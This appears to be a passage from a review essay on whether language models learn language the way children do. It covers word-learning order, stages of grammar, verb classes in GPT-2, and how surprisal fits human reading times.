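Frequency alone explained at least 91% of the variation in when the networks learned each word, but only about 1% in children. The figure for children understates the importance of frequency, because they constantly hear words like "the" but say them late, which hides the effect of frequency on other words. *From Exposure to Expectation* (Portillo López, 2026) looked only at nouns. It found that children tended to learn the ones they heard more often first, with a correlation of −0.59 between frequency and age across 225 Spanish nouns. Children and networks may therefore both depend on frequency but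 differ in what else helps them learn.

*Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) reports that the order in which a network learned words did not improve predictions of when children learn them, once those predictions took account of frequency, concreteness and word class. Models trained on the language around 20 particular children slightly improved predictions of which words each child could say, but counting how often each word occurred improved them slightly more.

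The pace of learning differs too. Frank and colleagues compared their networks with children aged 5 to 12 on a harder vocabulary test, and the children's scores again rose much more steeply with experience. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) reports a similar contrast.

### Stages of grammar

In *Language acquisition*, Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023) found a closer match in grammar. An earlier study of 54 Hebrew-speaking children had divided their progress into stages, starting with simple sentences, then questions with words like "what", then relative clauses. Evanson and colleagues trained 48 GPT-2 networks on Wikipedia from different random starting weights. For each kind of sentence, they tested whether the networks preferred the right singular or plural verb, and 46 of the 48 learned the three kinds in the children's order. If each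 network had followed one of the six possible orders at random, about eight would have matched.

The networks had the same design and training text, so they provide far fewer than 46 separate pieces of evidence. They were also tested differently from the children, who were counted as knowing a construction if they used it in a recording of about 150 utterances. When matching the verb to the nearest noun gave the wrong answer, the networks never scored above chance on relative clauses and barely reached chance on questions. Most of them had followed the children's order, but at the third stage they seem to have matched the verb to the nearest noun instead of following the rule.

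Simple sentences are more common and less complex than nested ones. Evanson and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether frequency or complexity determined the order of learning. Either could produce the same order in two learners that had little else in common.

### Verb classes before verbs

*Humans and transformer LMs* (Jian and Manning, 2026) examined whether GPT-2 first learns general patterns or facts about individual words. Researchers disagree about which of these children learn first. Some think children start from abstract categories, because they understand new verbs from sentence structure and make mistakes like "you can't happy me". Others think children start from memorised phrases, as Naomi seemed to do with "can", because young children often use a verb only with nouns they have heard it with.

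Jian and Manning compared verbs like "give" and "sell" with verbs like "go" and "walk". After "to the", the first kind usually leads to a recipient, such as "family", and the second to a place, such as "airport". At 450 points in training, they measured how much the network's predictions differed from verb to verb. If A and B are the probabilities of each possible next word after two verbs, and M is the average of A and B, the difference is

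½ Σ A log₂(A/M) + ½ Σ B log₂(B/M)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "family" and "airport" are the only possible nouns. The network gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 after "give", 0.7 and 0.3 after "sell", and 0.2 and 0.8 after "go". The difference between "give" and "sell" is then 0.01 bits, while the difference between "give" and "go" is 0.28 bits. This network has learned the two classes but very little about what distinguishes "give" from "sell".

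GPT-2 went through such a phase. It began to separate the two classes 50 training steps before it began to separate verbs within a class. With two other classes, which included "speak" and "spray", both changes began at the same time. Differences between individual verbs never came first in GPT-2, but they did in a simple model of memorisation, which counted the words near each verb in the same training text.

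The network also learned different constructions at separate times, first which verbs need an object, then the verb classes, then relative clauses. Evanson and colleagues had found that their networks improved on nearly everything from the start, though they measured learning differently. Jian and Manning say the order fits what linguists expect of children, but they did not test children, and they accept that frequency might explain the order.

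### How two-year-olds use "the" and "a"

In *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models*, Vázquez Martínez and Yang (2026) compared models with children, using recordings of 12 two- and three-year-olds talking to their mothers. The researchers removed each "the" or "a" a child had said before a noun, and calculated the probability that 45 language models assigned to each word in its place. They then applied two tests.

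The test of form was whether a speaker combines "a" and "the" freely with nouns, as in "a bath" and "the bath". The children used 25% of their nouns with both words. The expected figure for a speaker who combined them freely was 24%, given how often each noun came up and how strongly nouns tend to favour one of the two words.

The test of function was how often speakers switched between "a" or "an" and "the" when repeating a noun that someone else had just used. One mother asked whether her child had ever had "an itch", and the child replied, "That's the itch over there." Using "an" again would have been grammatical but odd. The children switched 23% of the time, and adults talking to each other 22%.

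Thirty models passed the test of form, including several trained on 10 million words, roughly what a two-year-old has heard. But two of the models trained on 10 million words would have switched about 43% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random choice. Only two models passed both tests, one trained on 100 million words and the other on 30 billion. Had the researchers tested only form, they would have found that some models trained on a child's amount of text matched two-year-olds.

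The standard for passing was lenient, because a model passed if its results did not differ significantly from the benchmark across 12 children. Many of the models had probably also trained on these recordings. That should have made the tests easier, so the failures are more informative than the passes.

### Predicting readers but not children

Portillo López mainly asked whether a model that predicts how adults read also predicts when children learn words. He used three language models to calculate the surprisal of the Spanish nouns, both in a fixed phrase about what "mom picked up" and in things adults had said to children. Children tended to learn the less predictable nouns later, but mainly because those nouns were also rarer. Once he had accounted for frequency and word length, no measure of surprisal explained more than a further 1.1% of the variation in when children learned the nouns.

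One of the same models did predict how long 45 Chilean adults looked at words in short passages. Each extra bit of surprisal went with about 1.3% more looking time, after allowing for word frequency and length. The effect remained when the model was given only the previous three words, so a lack of context can't explain why surprisal was so little help with children.

On a common scale, the model's surprisal had a correlation of 0.20 with reading and 0.14 with age of learning in the fixed phrase, but this contrast could easily be due to chance. The model had also learned mostly from adult text, so it may be a poor guide to what a two-year-old expects. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat a fit to adult reading as evidence about learning. Giving a transformer a fading memory also improved its language learning but made it worse at predicting reading times.

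### How surprisal predicts reading times

Researchers have found in many languages that people spend longer reading words with higher surprisal. According to surprisal theory, this is because a word takes more effort the less a reader expects it. The theory assumes that readers have an implicit language model in their heads, and *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) explains that researchers use a trained network as a stand-in for it.

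*Beyond Static and Linear* (2026) sets out the usual test. Researchers first fit a statistical model that predicts the time spent on each word from its length, frequency and position, and from the word before it, since slow reading tends to spill over to the next word. They then fit another that also includes surprisal. The network's score is the improvement:

Δ = log-likelihood with surprisal − log-likelihood without it

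Suppose someone spends 300 milliseconds on "tortoise". Without surprisal the predicted time is 240, and with it the predicted time is 280. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds in both cases, the improvement for this word is

(60² − 20²) / (2 × 100²) = 0.16

The researchers combine such differences over thousands of words.

### Better predictions, worse fit

Early studies found that networks that predicted text better also fitted reading times better. According to *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026), this held for larger networks, newer designs and bigger training sets. This pattern seemed to suggest that people and networks were approaching the same ideal.

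The trend then reversed. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) tested 13 transformers from two families and found that the better they predicted text, the worse they fitted reading times. The larger ones especially underestimated the time people spend on names. A network that has memorised a lot of text may give "Schwarzenegger" a probability close to 1 after "Arnold", but a reader still needs time to read a long and unusual word. The statistical model of reading times then compensates by overestimating the time spent on words like "could" and "and".

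*A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) reviews other explanations. Larger networks seem to learn more about rare words than any person does, so they predict these words where readers don't expect them. The test passages might also have been in the training data, but the effect persists when researchers filter them out. Networks whose predictions resemble those from simple counts of short word sequences fit reading times best.

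*The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times* (2024) found a more extreme mismatch when people read the same text twice. With the first reading still in its context, the network predicted nearly every word of the second. Surprisal therefore fell almost to zero and no longer predicted reading times, so people evidently don't remember a passage that well.

A good fit means that a network's predictions roughly match an ordinary reader's expectations. A small network's predictions may match because it lacks the capacity to learn more, so the match is weak evidence that it learned the way the reader did.

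### A good fit without an explanation

Nair and Phillips (2026), in *Across the Levels of Analysis*, compare surprisal theory to an idea from the 1960s, when psychologists hoped to explain how hard a sentence is by counting the grammatical transformations needed to derive it, such as turning an active sentence into a passive. The idea produced some lasting results about which constructions are harder, but cognitive scientists now cite it mainly as a warning. Nair and Phillips think surprisal theory has the same weakness, because it also explains difficulty with a single general-purpose number and leaves out what the mind does with each word.

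In a language model, a predictable word differs from an unpredictable one only in its probability. A reader may find a word easier for other reasons too. For example, "nurse" may be easier to read after "doctor" because the two words are associated, even if the sentence gives no reason to expect a nurse. Nair and Phillips cite evidence that the models' probabilities combine the effects of word association with those of expectation from the sentence.

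They also list cases that surprisal explains badly. One involves sentences like "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", where readers first take the deer to be what the man hunted and have to start again at "ran". *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) describes how researchers use ordinary sentences to estimate the extra reading time per bit of surprisal, then apply that rate to the misleading ones. If surprisal were the whole explanation, the rate should predict reading times for both, but people slow down more on the misleading sentences than the models' surprisal predicts.

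In predictive coding, each level of the brain predicts activity in the level below and receives only the errors in those predictions. Nair and Phillips report that a model built on this principle predicts reading times for ordinary reading about as well as language models of similar size. The two kinds of model work differently but make similar predictions, so their fit to reading times can't show which is closer to the brain.

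A defender of surprisal theory could accept most of this. The theory is about what makes a word difficult, a question at Marr's computational level, and Nair and Phillips agree that the models estimate predictability well. Their objection matters more to the claim that people and networks learn alike, because that claim is about procedure.

### What would make a match informative

A network can't be imitating its training text if the text lacks the pattern being tested. Filtered-corpus training is one way to ensure this, and the study of phrases like "two fluffy dogs" used another. A third is to test for mistakes that English-speaking children make but adults hardly ever write, such as "goed" and "foots". If a network came to prefer "goed" to "went" partway through training, it would not be copying the people who wrote its text.

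Agreement among different architectures can also be useful evidence, but what it shows depends on the claim. Chang and Bergen's LSTMs and transformers learned words in largely the same order, which differed from children's. The difference probably comes from something all the networks shared, such as learning only from text. If they had all matched the children, that would have been good evidence that the order in which children learn words comes from the language they hear. It would have been poor evidence about children's learning procedure, since several procedures would have produced the same order. Evidence about the procedure requires one kind of network to match people where otherwise similar networks fail. Shah and colleagues recommend also comparing networks with simpler statistical models to find out what the network adds.

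Shah and colleagues also point out that similar learning curves show only a correlation, and they want researchers to intervene on the supposed cause. *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (2026) did so by varying the training text. Models trained on child-directed speech learned the meanings of verbs well before they became good at grammar, while models trained on written text learned the two closer together in time. To apply this to children, researchers would need to show that those who hear more child-directed speech also have a longer gap between learning verb meanings and learning grammar.

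Shared errors are usually better evidence of similar learning than shared successes, because there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose a child and a network each misjudge 10 sentences out of 100. If their errors were unrelated, they would share about one, so sharing eight would need an explanation. But some sentences are hard for almost any learner, so the best evidence comes from errors on sentences that a different kind of learner would find easy. Vázquez Martínez and Yang mention that children learning English spend years saying things like "He eat cookies", while children learning Spanish rarely make the equivalent mistake. A network that made this error in English but not in Spanish would match children on something much more specific than an average score.

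### Testing the verb study against these conditions

Jian and Manning's experiment deals well with the objection that GPT-2 might only be imitating people. Its training text came from web pages, which reflect verb classes but don't record the order in which anyone learned them. The counting model was trained on the same text and learned individual verbs first, so the text alone did not force GPT-2 to learn the classes first.

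The result held in three training runs, but all three used the small version of GPT-2, so there is little evidence about other architectures. Training an LSTM on the same text would help show whether the order depends on the transformer's design.

The study also did not vary frequency, the supposed cause. Researchers could test whether frequency determined the order in which GPT-2 learned by deleting most of the training sentences that show which verbs need an object, until these were rarer than relative clauses. If GPT-2 then learned relative clauses first, its original order of learning would be due more to English text than to how GPT-2 learns.

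The biggest gap is in what we know about children, because researchers disagree about whether they learn classes first. Suppose a researcher thinks both views are equally likely. She gives a network that learns like a child a 90% chance of learning classes first if children do, and a 10% chance if they don't, which averages to 50%. If she also gives a network that doesn't learn like a child a 50% chance, GPT-2's result doesn't change s, her probability that GPT-2 learns like a child.

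Errors could help show whether a language model learns the way children do. A child who says "you can't happy me" has applied a pattern too widely. GPT-2 might do the same during the phase when it has learned verb classes but little about individual verbs. Researchers could check by measuring the probability it gives to such phrases throughout training. If the probability rose and then fell, and the phrases were the ones children produce, GPT-2 would be making the same mistake as children, and it could hardly have learned that mistake from web pages.
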